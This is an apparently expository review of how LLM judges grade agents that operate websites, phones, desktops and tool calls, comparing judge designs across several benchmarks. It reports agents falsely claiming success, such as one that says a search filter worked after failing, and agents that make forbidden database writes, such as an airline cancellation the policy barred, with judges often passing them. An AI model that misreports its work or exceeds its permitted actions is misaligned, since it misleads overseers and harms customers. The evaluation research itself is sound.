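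## Grading agents that use websites, phones and computers

An agent that works through a screen leaves a much longer record than a written answer. At each step it sees a screen, writes some reasoning, then clicks, types or scrolls. The runs that Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected for *OSWorld-Pro*, a benchmark of desktop tasks, averaged 55 steps, each with a full-size screenshot. Few judges receive the whole record, so their verdicts depend partly on what the developer leaves out.

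### What the judge sees

| Input | What the judge can miss |
|---|---|
| The final screenshot | Anything the agent did earlier that the last screen doesn't show |
| A sample of the screenshots | Brief events between the sampled screens, and small text if the images are shrunk |
| The text of the page | Layout, colours and the content of pictures |
| The list of actions, often with the agent's reasoning | Whether each action had the effect the agent expected |
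| Another model's summary of the run | Anything the summarising model overlooked or misread |

Suppose a user asks a phone agent to set an alarm for 7:00. The agent sets it and returns to the home screen, so the final screenshot contains no evidence of the alarm. The list of actions shows that the agent pressed "save", but not whether the phone accepted the setting. A screenshot from the middle of the run would show whether it did, but the sample may not include that screenshot.

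Page text usually comes from the accessibility tree, a structured list of the page's buttons, fields and labels, which browsers also provide to screen readers. It can contain attributes that a screenshot doesn't show, but a judge that reads only this text can't tell, for example, which television has the widest frame.

Researchers began using LLM judges for web agents soon after they began using them for chatbots. In 2024, He and colleagues used one to grade WebVoyager, an agent that browses real websites, and reported that the judge's verdicts correlated well with people's. The same year, Pan and colleagues compared four judges on WebArena, a set of tasks on self-hosted websites such as a shop and a forum. Their best judge agreed with WebArena's rule-based checker 80.6% of the time, but nobody had established how often the checker was right.

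### AgentRewardBench

Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of grader against experts in *AgentRewardBench*. They collected 1,302 trajectories from agents built on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-VL. The tasks came from five benchmarks: WebArena, VisualWebArena (its picture-based counterpart), AssistantBench (which uses the live web), and WorkArena and WorkArena++ (which use ServiceNow's business software).

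Six experts who research web agents reviewed the screenshots, actions and reasoning. For each run they recorded whether the agent succeeded, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it got stuck in a loop. A second expert labelled the GPT-4o agent's runs on WebArena and agreed with the first on success 89.3% of the time.

Lù and colleagues designed a judge that receives the goal, the agent's actions and reasoning, and the final page as text or a screenshot. They compared it with Pan and colleagues' design, which uses similar input, and with NNetNav, in which a model first summarises how the page changed from step to step.

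| Grader | Form in which it sees the pages | Precision | Recall | Recall / precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Text of the final page | 69.8% | 83.1% | 1.19 |
| GPT-4o | Final screenshot | 68.1% | 80.3% | 1.18 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Text of the final page | 68.8% | 81.6% | 1.19 |
| GPT-4o in Pan and colleagues' design | Final screenshot | 67.6% | 71.5% | 1.06 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Text of the final page | 67.7% | 79.0% | 1.17 |
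| Llama 3.3 70B in the NNetNav design | Summary of the changes | 52.5% | 82.4% | 1.57 |
| The benchmarks' own rules | – | 83.8% | 55.9% | 0.67 |

The last column gives the number of successes a grader reports for every real one. With a correct passes, b false passes and c false fails:

Recall / precision = [a / (a + c)] / [a / (a + b)] = (a + b) / (a + c) = reported successes / actual successes

GPT-4o with page text therefore reported 19% too many successes, while the rules reported a third too few. The published figures imply the following counts for the 1,106 trajectories in the test set, of which the experts considered 295 successful:

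| Grader | Reported successes | False passes | False fails | Agreement with the experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with page text | 351 | 106 | 50 | 86% |
| Rules | 197 | 32 | 130 | 85% |

The two graders agreed with the experts almost equally often, but one overstated the agents' success rate and the other understated it. A grader can have a ratio close to 1 and still make many errors if those errors cancel out. Pan and colleagues' design had a ratio of 1.06 but made about 185 errors, compared with 156 for GPT-4o with page text.

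The ratio also varied between agents. GPT-4o overcounted successes by 3% for the Llama agent and by 42% for the Qwen agent. A ratio measured on one agent may therefore be badly wrong for another.

Lù and colleagues conclude from the low precision that LLM judges are not yet a reliable way to assess agents. About 30% of GPT-4o's passes were wrong, which is a serious problem for a developer who wants to train a model on the runs that passed. But the share was that high partly because most runs failed; the judge passed only about 13% of the failed runs. Its precision was 94.6% on WorkArena, where 58% of the runs succeeded, and 63.0% on the harder WorkArena++, where only 15% did.

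The rules usually failed because they were too rigid. One WebArena task asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent answered Acadia National Park in a full sentence, and the checker rejected the answer because it accepted only the name. On the WebArena runs, the experts agreed with the rules about 77% of the time and with the GPT-4o judge about 81% of the time. Pan and colleagues' figure of 80.6% therefore measures agreement with a checker that was often wrong, and a more accurate judge could have scored lower.

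### Believing the agent's account

Seeing the final page helped the judges less than one might expect. When Lù and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini neither the page text nor the screenshot, its F1 score fell only from about 71 to 67. It could still read the agent's actions and reasoning, which seem to have determined most of its verdicts. Supplying both the text and the screenshot worked no better than supplying just one.

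Many of the judge's errors came from accepting an agent's reasoning when it was wrong, although accurate reasoning is useful. One user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row but stated in its reasoning that this was the right one, and the judge passed the run. In another run, an agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then claimed that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim in its explanation.

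Judges also made errors that did not stem from a false claim by the agent. One agent was asked to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box, but it put the cereal in the basket and stopped. In its explanation, the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it. Another agent found the driving time a user wanted but reported that the task was impossible instead of giving the time. The judge detected the time on the screen and passed the run.

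The judges were very poor at recognising side effects. GPT-4o with page text caught 91.7% of the runs that the experts had flagged, but its precision was only 7.7%, compared with 6.5% for flagging runs at random. The published figures imply that it flagged about 860 of the 1,106 runs, although the experts found side effects in only 72. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a screenshot flagged far fewer runs, but its precision was only 14.1% and it missed more than half of the real cases.

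The wording of the question may be part of the problem. It covers unnecessary actions that *could* lead to unintended side effects, so a literal reader could say yes to almost any wasted click. Loops are easier to define, and GPT-4o recognised them well, with 80.4% precision and 96.9% recall.

### More screenshots or sharper ones

Newer judges can look at many screenshots at once. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduced MobileJudgeBench, which contains 931 runs by four agents in 68 Android apps. Two to four graduate students labelled each run and settled disagreements by discussion. They considered 53% of the runs successful.

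Wang, Gu and colleagues tested five judge designs from earlier benchmarks and a simple one of their own, each with five models: GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GLM-4.6V and Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

| Judge design | What the judge sees | Accuracy, from the worst model to the best |
|---|---|---|
| A3, final state | Last screenshot and its text | 76.4% to 83.8% |
| A3, essential states | Screenshots, checked against sub-goals that a model derives from the task | 78.1% to 83.7% |
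| AndroidArena | Actions and screen text | 79.0% to 88.2% |
| SPA-Bench | All screenshots, with the agent's taps marked | 80.1% to 90.6% |
| AgentRewardBench | Last screenshot, its text and a summary of the steps | 82.8% to 89.3% |
| Simple judge | Actions and up to 48 screenshots | 84.9% to 90.9% |

The simple judge was the most accurate design with three of the models and came within 1.2 points of the best with the other two. Its prompt tells the model to judge the outcome rather than the path, to count a task as a success if it was completed midway through the run, and to be neither too strict nor too lenient. Splitting the task into sub-goals took extra work and produced worse verdicts. Xue and colleagues instead trained a model for the job, WebJudge, a 7-billion-parameter judge of web agents associated with their benchmark Online-Mind2Web.

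The best accuracy, 90.9%, is higher than the 88.4% agreement between pairs of students, but these figures measure different things. The judge's accuracy is its agreement with the final labels, whereas the students' figure compares two individual opinions. If each student matched the final label with probability q, independently of the others, then:

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.884, so q ≈ 0.94

On that assumption, a single student was right about 94% of the time, which is slightly better than the best judge.

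Wang, Gu and colleagues also tested whether a judge should see a few sharp screenshots or many blurry ones. The four settings below use roughly the same total number of pixels, equal to three or four full-size screenshots.

| Maximum number of screenshots | Share of the original pixels | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | All | 87.1% | 83.8% |
| 16 | 1/4 | 91.2% | 86.5% |
| 48 | 1/16 | 90.6% | 85.6% |
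| 192 | 1/64 | 86.6% | 82.3% |

A limit of 16 screenshots worked best, although for GPT-5-mini it beat a limit of 48 by only about six runs. Performance dropped at 192 because the higher limit made all the screenshots harder to read and added almost no new ones, since only 12 of the 931 runs had more than 48.

How the screenshots were chosen made little difference. With a limit of eight, accuracy was 89.6% for evenly spaced screenshots and 89.3% for those chosen around informative actions, such as typing or switching apps. Adding the text of the screens barely helped. With only three screenshots, adding the agent's reasoning improved GPT-5-mini's accuracy by almost two points but did not improve Qwen's.

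These runs were short, and 16 screens sampled from a run of several hundred steps would have much larger gaps between them. Still, for everyday phone tasks, a developer can probably get most of the available accuracy with a plain prompt and about a dozen readable screenshots. Judges that did well on the benchmark also generally ranked agents more accurately.

### When missing evidence makes a judge strict

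Wang, Gu and colleagues examined the runs that at least four of the five older designs misjudged. There were 48 such runs with GPT-5-mini as the judge, 30 of them false fails, and 78 with Qwen, 71 of them false passes. Only 22 runs appeared in both groups.

The models' errors also had different causes. When GPT-5-mini marked a successful run as a failure, it was most often because it relied on the last screen and missed earlier evidence. In other cases it didn't recognise an unfamiliar screen as a sign of success, or the change was not visible in the screenshots. When Qwen made an error, it had usually overlooked a condition in the task, such as finding the *nearest* car park, or accepted a partly finished task. Both models sometimes passed a run because the screen looked right, without checking the answer on it.

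Each model's tendency to over-report or under-report success seems less consistent when the results are broken down by judge design. The table shows the ratio of reported to actual successes, calculated from each judge's precision and recall.

| Judge design | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Last screenshot and its text (A3) | 0.68 | 1.01 |
| Last screenshot, its text and a summary of the steps (AgentRewardBench) | 0.83 | 1.19 |
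| All screenshots (SPA-Bench) | 1.09 | 1.34 |
| Actions and up to 48 screenshots (simple judge) | 1.08 | 1.12 |

GPT-5-mini was strict when it was given only the last screen and slightly lenient when it was given the whole run. Qwen was more lenient than GPT-5-mini in every row. GPT-5-mini seems to have marked runs as failures when it had no proof of success, so much of its apparent strictness came from a lack of evidence. The prompts also differed between the designs, so the number of screenshots may not explain the entire change. But a developer whose judge rejects too many good runs should check what the judge is given before replacing the model.

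### Judging every step

A verdict on the whole run doesn't show where the agent went wrong. For OSWorld-Pro, Wang, Zhang and colleagues divided 305 desktop tasks into 2,814 subgoals that an agent must complete in order. A task to add a closing slide to a presentation might have four subgoals: open the file, create the slide, change its title and save the file under a new name.

For each step, the judge decides which subgoal the agent is working on, whether that subgoal is feasible, whether the step advances it, and whether the step completes it. If the agent clicks "New Slide" and the slide appears, the step advances and completes the second subgoal, while closing a menu afterwards does neither.

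Wang, Zhang and colleagues first asked the judge about every combination of step and subgoal separately, which takes about 500 requests for an average run. They then tried one request per step, but each request listed the subgoals that earlier steps had targeted, so the requests had to run one after another and were slow. In the final version, the judge receives the entire run in one request, with each action drawn onto its screenshot because raw click coordinates are hard to interpret.

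Such a request can contain hundreds of screenshots and take up 500 megabytes. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models accepted it. Claude, Gemini and open models returned errors, so the services' technical limits ruled them out as judges before anyone could compare their accuracy.

The table compares GPT-5.6-Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, with a human reviewer who labelled the runs without seeing the original annotator's labels. Both scores measure agreement with the annotators. The first four rows give macro F1, and the last gives the share of subgoals with the correct final status.

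| Decision | GPT-5.6-Sol | Human reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal the step targets | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Whether the subgoal is feasible | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Whether the step makes progress | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Whether the step completes the subgoal | 94.3 | 97.6 |
| Whether the agent completed the subgoal at any point | 94.1% | 95.6% |

The judge was nearly as good as a person at recognising finished work, and cost about 80 cents per run. It was much worse at recognising that a subgoal was impossible, for example because a file was missing. People considered the subgoal impossible in 15.3% of cases, but the judge did so in only 5.1%.

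Wang, Zhang and colleagues suspect that feasibility and progress are more subjective than completion. An option may seem missing until someone opens the right submenu, and a step that adds a feature but introduces a bug may or may not count as progress. This explains some of the gap, but the human reviewer faced the same ambiguities and still scored above 90 on both. The judge's progress and feasibility labels are therefore weak evidence about how an agent spent its time, although its completion labels are good.

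The main OSWorld-Pro score is the share of tasks in which the agent completed every feasible subgoal, so the judge's errors on single subgoals add up, as they do in a long rubric. A typical task has nine subgoals. At 94.1% accuracy per subgoal, the judge would get all nine right 58% of the time if its errors were independent, and probably somewhat more often in practice. Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared the share of subgoals completed in each task. The judge's figure differed from the annotators' by 7 points on average, and the human reviewer's differed by 4 points.

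### A deliberately strict judge

Some developers prefer a judge that rarely passes a failed run, even if it rejects many good ones. Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared three models as judges for *MM-ToolSandBox*, in which agents call software tools to act on photos, documents and screenshots from a simulated user. They chose Claude 4.5 Sonnet because it agreed best with experts and had the lowest rate of false passes.

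This judge reads the conversation along with every tool call and its result. It then checks whether the agent completed the task, followed the instructions, used the tools properly, avoided side effects and reported accurate information. A run passes only if it meets all five criteria, which makes the judge stricter.

Three experts independently labelled 100 runs, with an average kappa of 0.78 between pairs. The majority of them passed 44 runs and the judge passed 34. Two of the judge's passes were wrong, which leaves 32 correct passes and 12 false fails:

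Agreement rate = (100 − 2 − 12) / 100 = 86%

Precision = 32 / 34 = 94%

Recall = 32 / 44 = 73%

Recall / precision = 34 / 44 = 0.77

The agreement rate is the same as for GPT-4o on AgentRewardBench, but here the judge undercounted successes by 23% instead of overcounting them by 19%. Ma and colleagues therefore describe their published success rates as a lower bound. That is reasonable for the average over these runs, but 100 runs are too few to show that it holds for each of the 12 models they tested.

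### Judges that inspect the environment

A judge that only reads a record can't check anything the record leaves out. In 2024, Zhuge and colleagues proposed giving the judge tools to look for evidence itself, and called this Agent-as-a-Judge. They applied it mainly to software development. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on 155 tasks and 516 trajectories involving web searches, files and databases, and office programs.

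For the office tasks, a program repeats the agent's recorded actions on a fresh machine until it reaches the same final state, so the judge can examine the document directly. For the search tasks, the judge opens web pages. When one agent claimed that the film *The Beekeeper* opened in China and the United States on the same day, the judge visited the cited pages and found the date 12 January 2024 for both countries.

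Shi and colleagues ran two models with and without tools. The last two columns cover only the 104 office trajectories and are calculated from the published error rates.

| Judge | F1 without tools | F1 with tools | Office accuracy without tools | Office accuracy with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 59.0 | 72.4 | 60% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.5 | 77.3 | 68% | 81% |

The tools helped most with office documents. On the presentation tasks, GPT-5-mini rejected two thirds of the successful runs without tools and 29% with them, while its rate of false passes barely changed. As on the phone benchmark, better evidence mainly reduced wrongful rejections.

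Accuracy is a better guide here than F1, which favors lenient judges. Half of the office runs succeeded, so a judge that passed every run would have an F1 of 67. GPT-5-mini without tools had a lower F1 than that in all three office programs, although its verdicts were slightly better than guessing.

Part of the gain may come just from seeing the result. The supplied office trajectories were raw lists of actions, and a judge can infer little about the edited document from the position of a click. Good screenshots might have closed some of the gap with fewer resources, since several judges on MobileJudgeBench reached about 90% without operating the phone.

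A stronger model can also make up for a lack of tools. Gemini 3 Pro without tools scored 75.1, higher than GPT-5-mini with tools but lower than DeepSeek with tools. Tools did not always help. With them, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on the file tasks fell from 69.8 to 62.7, and GPT-5-mini did worse on one type of search task when it ran in a different agent framework.

Shi and colleagues say the cost is substantially higher but give no amounts. Because of the cost, they ran only two models with tools on the full benchmark and tested four others on a subset. Each office run needed its own cloud machine. They also had to exclude tasks whose final state changed from one replay to the next and searches for information that goes out of date quickly, such as prices. The method therefore suits a test environment that a developer can reset, and would be much harder to use for an agent that has just bought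 something on a real website.

A judge can find the right evidence and still give the wrong verdict. In the office tasks, 60% to 67% of DeepSeek's errors came from misreading what a tool returned. In a file task, an agent was supposed to find and rename a particular paper but never renamed anything. The judge searched for the new file, found that it didn't exist and wrote that the agent had not created it. The recorded verdict was still a pass, perhaps because the run ended before the judge gave its final answer or because the software extracted the wrong part of its output.

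## Grading tool calls and changes to data

Many agents act through tool calls rather than a screen. A tool call is a request to run a named function with particular arguments, such as "cancel reservation" with a booking number. Other software runs the function and returns the result, and the agent then decides what to call next. Some calls only read data, while others, known as writes, change it.

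Because a tool call is a short, structured record, a program can check its name, arguments and place in the sequence without interpreting prose. The program can also compare the database after the run with its expected state. But both checks require knowing the correct result in advance. A company rarely does for a new customer request, so it may use an LLM judge instead.

### What a program can check

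Suppose a bank customer asks whether a purchase of $184.73 at 9:45 in the morning looks unusual for them. The expected solution has three tool calls, one to measure how unusual the time is, one to measure how unusual the amount is, and one to combine the two results. The agent can make the first two calls in either order, but both must come before the third.

This request comes from a benchmark that Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *AgentJudgeBench*, built to test LLM judges. Each of its 3,808 workflows offers the agent 8 to 19 tools and has a reference, an expected sequence of two to five calls. A program compares the agent's calls with the reference on four metrics:

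| Metric | How the program calculates it |
|---|---|
| Tool selection | 1 minus the number of missing and extra tools divided by the number of expected tools, with a minimum of 0 |
| Parameter structure | For each call, 1 if the argument names match the reference, 0.5 if there are only extra ones, and 0 if any are missing or the tool is unexpected; then the average over all calls |
| Sequence | The share of positions in the reference at which the agent called the right tool |
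| Query coverage | The share of expected tools that the agent called at all |

The program checks the names of arguments but not their values, so a call with the wrong purchase amount can still get full marks.

Llama 3.3 70B called the right three tools for the bank customer but swapped the order of the first two. The program gave it 1 on every metric except sequence, where it scored 0.33 because only the last call was in the expected position. The swap was harmless, but the program cannot detect whether a change in order matters.

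The LLM judges score the same four metrics, using only 0, 0.5 and 1. Alignment measures how close their scores are to the program's:

Alignment = 100 × average of (1 − |program's score − judge's score|)

QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, gave the bank example 1 on all four metrics, so its alignment was:

100 × (1 + 1 + 0.33 + 1) / 4 = 83.3%

QwQ-32B lost 16.7 points here for accepting a valid order. Alignment therefore measures agreement with this program, and the program is not always right.

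### Full marks by default

Verma and colleagues had five models generate the calls: SmolLM3-3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-32B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4. Each request had an easy, a medium and a hard wording. The harder wordings were vaguer, but the expected calls stayed the same. Six judges then scored the calls, once with the reference in the prompt and once without. The table gives each judge's average alignment across the five generating models.

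| Judge | Easy, with reference | Easy, without | Hard, with reference | Hard, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 92.3% | 90.6% | 82.8% | 78.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 91.4% | 90.4% | 82.7% | 78.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.8% | 90.7% | 80.2% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.4% | 91.0% | 80.8% | 79.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.5% | 89.6% | 80.9% | 77.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.1% | 90.7% | 78.0% | 78.7% |
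| A judge that always gives 1 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 75.5% | 75.5% |

The six judges' average alignment fell by 8 points from easy to hard requests when they had the reference and by 12 points when they did not. On hard requests without a reference, all six were within two points of one another. Verma and colleagues describe this as a ceiling, a band of 77% to 82% that even the strongest judges could not exceed. The judges' averages fall within that band, but the results for individual pairs of judge and generating model range from 69.0% to 84.6% and depend mostly on the generating model. All six judges scored between 69% and 74% on SmolLM3-3B's calls and between 83% and 85% on Llama 3.3 70B's.

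The last row of the table helps explain why. If a judge always gives 1, its match with a program score of p is 1 − |p − 1| = p, so its alignment is the program's average score for the calls. Both versions of the prompt included an instruction to give 1 unless there was a clear structural violation. Without a reference, the judges seem to have given 1 most of the time, so their alignment mainly reflected how good the calls were. On the hard requests, Llama 3.3 70B's calls had an average program score of 84.5%, and the best of the six judges had an alignment of 84.6%.

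Verma and colleagues say that a judge whose scores were unrelated to the program's would reach 50% on average. But most of the calls are correct, so a judge that always gives 1 is a more useful baseline. On hard requests without a reference, the six judges beat this baseline by only 2 to 4 points. On easy requests with a reference, gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored below it. The published averages may weight the workflows slightly differently, so gaps of about a point mean little.

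Another experiment changed the default score in the prompt without a reference from 1 to 0.5. On hard requests, this raised the judges' average alignment from 70.6% to 76.2% for SmolLM3-3B and from 77.2% to 81.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, but by at most one point for the other three models. Verma and colleagues conclude that for stronger models, the difficulty of the task causes most of the ceiling. The result would also be expected if judges overlooked errors, because a generous default lowers alignment less when there are fewer errors to overlook.

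The judges agreed with one another on 79.1% of scores when they had the reference and 92.6% when they did not, and kappa was 0.42 with it and 0.56 without it. This agreement does not show that the judges were accurate, because judges that give nearly everything full marks will agree on most items.

When two judges disagreed, at least one of them had usually given half credit. This was true of about 95% of disagreements between QwQ-32B and gpt-oss-120b, the pair that agreed most often, and 97% of those between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-20b, the pair that agreed least. Claude gave 1 and gpt-oss-20b gave 0.5 in 18% of all the cases they both scored. The prompt reserves 0.5 for things such as a "minor" ordering issue but doesn't define "minor", so the judges had to decide for themselves what counted, much as they did with "incomplete" answers to the climate questions.

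Switching off QwQ-32B's reasoning changed its alignment by no more than 0.3 points in any of 24 comparisons. Verma and colleagues infer that its lead comes from its training and not from reasoning while judging. But the differences are so small that the setting may not have stopped the model from reasoning. Comparing the lengths of its outputs with the setting on and off could help check this. Changing the temperature also had little effect.

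The form of the prompt mattered more. When the judge had a reference, a prompt that defined each metric raised Qwen3-32B's alignment on Llama 3.3 70B's calls by 4.8 to 6.5 points over a short general instruction. When QwQ-32B judged SmolLM3-3B, the gain was 3.9 points on easy requests and 2.4 on medium ones, but the short instruction did slightly better on hard requests.

### When a reference lowers alignment

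Judges of short answers are far more accurate when they have a reference answer. On this task, a reference answer helped QwQ-32B and gpt-oss-120b but lowered GPT-5.4's average alignment by 1.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 3.9. Nearly all of the loss came from the sequence metric, where GPT-5.4 fell from 80.7% to 72.3% and Gemini from 80.4% to 64.2%.

Verma and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, by which they mean that these judges treat the order in the reference as the only correct one and mark down harmless variations. But the program also marks down every variation, so a judge anchored to the reference should agree with the program more. Anchoring could lower alignment only if it made the judge stricter than the program, for instance if the judge gave 0 to a sequence that the program scores at 0.67.

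In all three of Verma and colleagues' case studies, Gemini was too generous when it had the reference. They had searched for verdicts that were too generous with the reference but not without it. In one case, a user asks for the growth rate of bacteria in a cheese, then a safe storage temperature, then the shelf life at that temperature. The agent left out the last call, and the program gave the sequence a score of 0.67. With the reference, Gemini called the order logical and gave it 1. Without the reference, it gave 0.5, but cited a duplicate call rather than the missing one. The cases show that such errors happen, but they can't explain why the judge would mark down harmless changes in order.

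A further experiment replaced the reference with one from a different request that had the same pattern of dependencies. The judges scored calls by Llama 3.3 70B.

| Judge | Wording | Right reference | Wrong reference | No reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Easy | 90.7% | 92.5% | 95.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Medium | 86.4% | 86.4% | 92.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Hard | 78.9% | 78.9% | 84.6% |
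| QwQ-32B | Easy | 96.6% | 95.5% | 95.6% |
| QwQ-32B | Medium | 92.3% | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| QwQ-32B | Hard | 84.6% | 84.6% | 84.4% |

Verma and colleagues reasonably conclude that QwQ-32B ignores a reference that makes no sense. Gemini's result is better evidence against anchoring than for it, although they conclude that Gemini anchors to any reference, whatever it contains. A reference for another task lists different tools, so a judge that relied on it would reject almost every call. The program gave Llama's easy calls an average of 96%, so a judge that scored them all 0 would have an alignment of about 4%. Gemini's alignment was 92.5%, so it must have largely disregarded what the wrong reference contained.

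Something else about the prompt probably lowered Gemini's alignment. It could be the presence of a reference or the wording around it, because the two prompts contain different instructions. To grade sequence, for example, a judge given the prompt with a reference checks whether prerequisites come earlier, while a judge given the other prompt checks whether analysis comes before decisions and recommendations. Deleting the reference from the first prompt and rerunning it would separate these explanations, but Verma and colleagues don't report such a test.

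The experiment also left out GPT-5.4, so it provides no evidence about that model's smaller loss. Its figures for hard requests with the right reference are about 3 points lower than those in the main results, which give Gemini 82.2% and QwQ-32B 87.5% on the same model's calls. Measured against the main results, the wrong reference did lower Gemini's alignment on hard requests. The cause is still unknown, but developers can rely on the finding that a reference may make a judge worse, and should test judges with and without one.

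### How far the program matches people

To check the program, Verma and colleagues had people review its scores for 120 hard requests, with one person per request. The reviewers agreed with 92.7% of the 480 scores. They saw each score and only had to accept or reject it, so they probably agreed more often than if they had scored the calls from scratch.

Agreement was lowest for parameter structure, at 82.5%. In about 16 of the 21 disagreements on this metric, the agent had supplied extra arguments that the tool accepts but the reference doesn't include. The program took off half the credit, but the reviewers thought the call was fine. But only 0.83% of generated calls had this problem, and giving them full credit would change each judge's alignment by at most 0.1 points.

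On these 120 requests, QwQ-32B's scores aligned best with the program's, at 82.9%, followed by gpt-oss-120b at 82.2%. When the reviewers' corrections replaced the program's scores, gpt-oss-120b aligned best, at 79.4%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 74.5% and QwQ-32B at 74.3%. Verma and colleagues therefore recommend gpt-oss-120b to developers who care most about agreement with people.

The figures behind this recommendation don't fit the reported procedure. The reviewers changed 35 of the 480 scores, and each change can alter a match by at most 1, so the corrections could move a judge's alignment by at most 35/480, or 7.3 points. Yet the published alignments of four judges, including QwQ-32B, fell by 7.5 to 10.2 points. Until someone explains this discrepancy, gpt-oss-120b's lead on the human-reviewed scores is uncertain.

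The workflows are also synthetic, and the agents had to plan all their calls before seeing any results. A judge of these plans never has to detect that an agent misread a result or changed the wrong record.

### A cancellation that the policy forbade

In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) studied agents that change records. The tasks come from tau2-bench, in which a simulated customer contacts an airline or a shop, and the agent must follow the company's written policy. The benchmark stores the correct final state of the database and any required actions for each task. It passes an episode (one whole conversation) if the outcome matches.

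In one episode, a customer asks the airline's agent to cancel a reservation. The policy doesn't allow it, but the agent calls the cancellation tool anyway and the database records the cancellation. The benchmark fails the episode because the reservation should still exist. GPT-4.1-mini, acting as the judge, reads the conversation and the list of tool calls, but not the policy, and passes the episode. Without the policy, the agent appears to have carried out a customer's request and ended the conversation politely.

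Im ran 2,160 episodes with agents built on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini. The published figures give these counts:

| | Benchmark: pass | Benchmark: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: pass | 1,136 | 929 | 2,065 |
| Judge: fail | 17 | 78 | 95 |
| Total | 1,153 | 1,007 | 2,160 |

Agreement rate = (1,136 + 78) / 2,160 = 56.2%

A judge that passed every episode would have agreed with the benchmark 53.4% of the time, and the kappa for these counts is only about 0.07. When GPT-4.1-mini judged each episode twice, it repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time. Its 95.6% pass rate makes such high agreement likely, since two unrelated judges with that pass rate would agree about 92% of the time.

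The benchmark's score is also imperfect. Im and a colleague labelled 120 episodes without seeing any grader's verdict, and weighted the results to represent the full set. The benchmark's score matched their labels on whether the agent had handled the request correctly 81.8% of the time, and the judge's verdict matched 58.4% of the time. Nearly all of the judge's errors were false passes.

The human labels included 11 forbidden writes, in which an agent changed data that it should have left alone. The judge passed all of them. Im had shortened long transcripts and tool results to fit a limit, so the judge could have missed some evidence, but when it received the full text it still passed 10 of the 11. Im also tried stronger models and added the policy to the prompt. All the LLM judges in this table saw full transcripts:

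| Grader | Forbidden writes passed, of 11 | Wrong decisions about writes caught, of 53 | Fully correct episodes failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with the policy | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 14 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with the policy | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 51 | 40 |
| A rule that checks for unexpected or missing writes | 0 | 24 | 2 |
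| The benchmark's own score | 0 | 40 | 9 |

The 53 wrong decisions include the forbidden writes, necessary changes that the agent never made, and changes with the wrong content or timing.

Showing the judge the policy, the obvious remedy for the cancelled reservation, didn't help the two older models. With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol caught every forbidden write and almost every other wrong decision, but it also gave failing grades to 40 of the 55 episodes that the people considered fully correct, so its failing grades are nearly useless as a warning.

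Some of this strictness may come from a different standard. The two human labelers counted an episode as compliant if its final state respected the policy, even if the agent made a mistake and corrected it. A judge with the whole policy in its prompt might reasonably object to the mistake. The labelers also found compliance hard to judge. Their labels matched in only 74% of episodes (kappa 0.31), even after they had agreed on this standard.

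### One extra fact

The rule in the table uses no language model. It compares whether the task called for a write with whether a write took place:

| | A write took place | No write took place |
|---|---|---|
| The task called for a write | Pass | Fail |
| The task did not call for a write | Fail | Pass |

The cancelled reservation belongs in the bottom left cell, so it fails. The rule looks better than the judges on forbidden writes, but it uses the benchmark's answer key to tell whether a task calls for a write, and the judges don't have that information. When a customer asks for a forbidden cancellation, that fact alone almost determines the correct verdict. Im did not test a judge with that fact in its prompt.

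The rule was also certain to catch all 11, because an episode counted as a forbidden write only if the people considered the decision wrong and an unexpected write had taken place, and the rule itself checks for unexpected writes. The 53 wrong decisions are a fairer comparison. The rule caught 24 of them. In 25 of the 29 it missed, the agent was supposed to change something and did, but got the content or timing wrong. For example, if a customer asks to cancel one booking and the agent cancels another, the rule passes the episode. GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy caught ten more wrong decisions than the rule, but it failed 11 fully correct episodes, compared with the rule's 2.

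Eleven cases are too few to estimate how often a judge misses forbidden writes. If they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate would be about 72% to 100% for a judge that passed all 11, and about 23% to 83% for one that passed 6. The real uncertainty is greater, because each task appears 24 times in the full set and several of the 11 cases may come from the same task. The results show that GPT-4.1-mini often misses such writes, but the comparison between GPT-5.6 Sol, which passed 6, and GPT-4.1, which passed 9, could easily come out differently in a new sample.

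Im suggests that companies could use the rule by specifying in advance whether each type of request should lead to a write. That would work for a question about baggage fees, which should never change a booking. Cancellations are harder because the same request is allowed for some reservations and forbidden for others. A person or program would have to check the conditions for each booking, which is most of what the judge was supposed to do.

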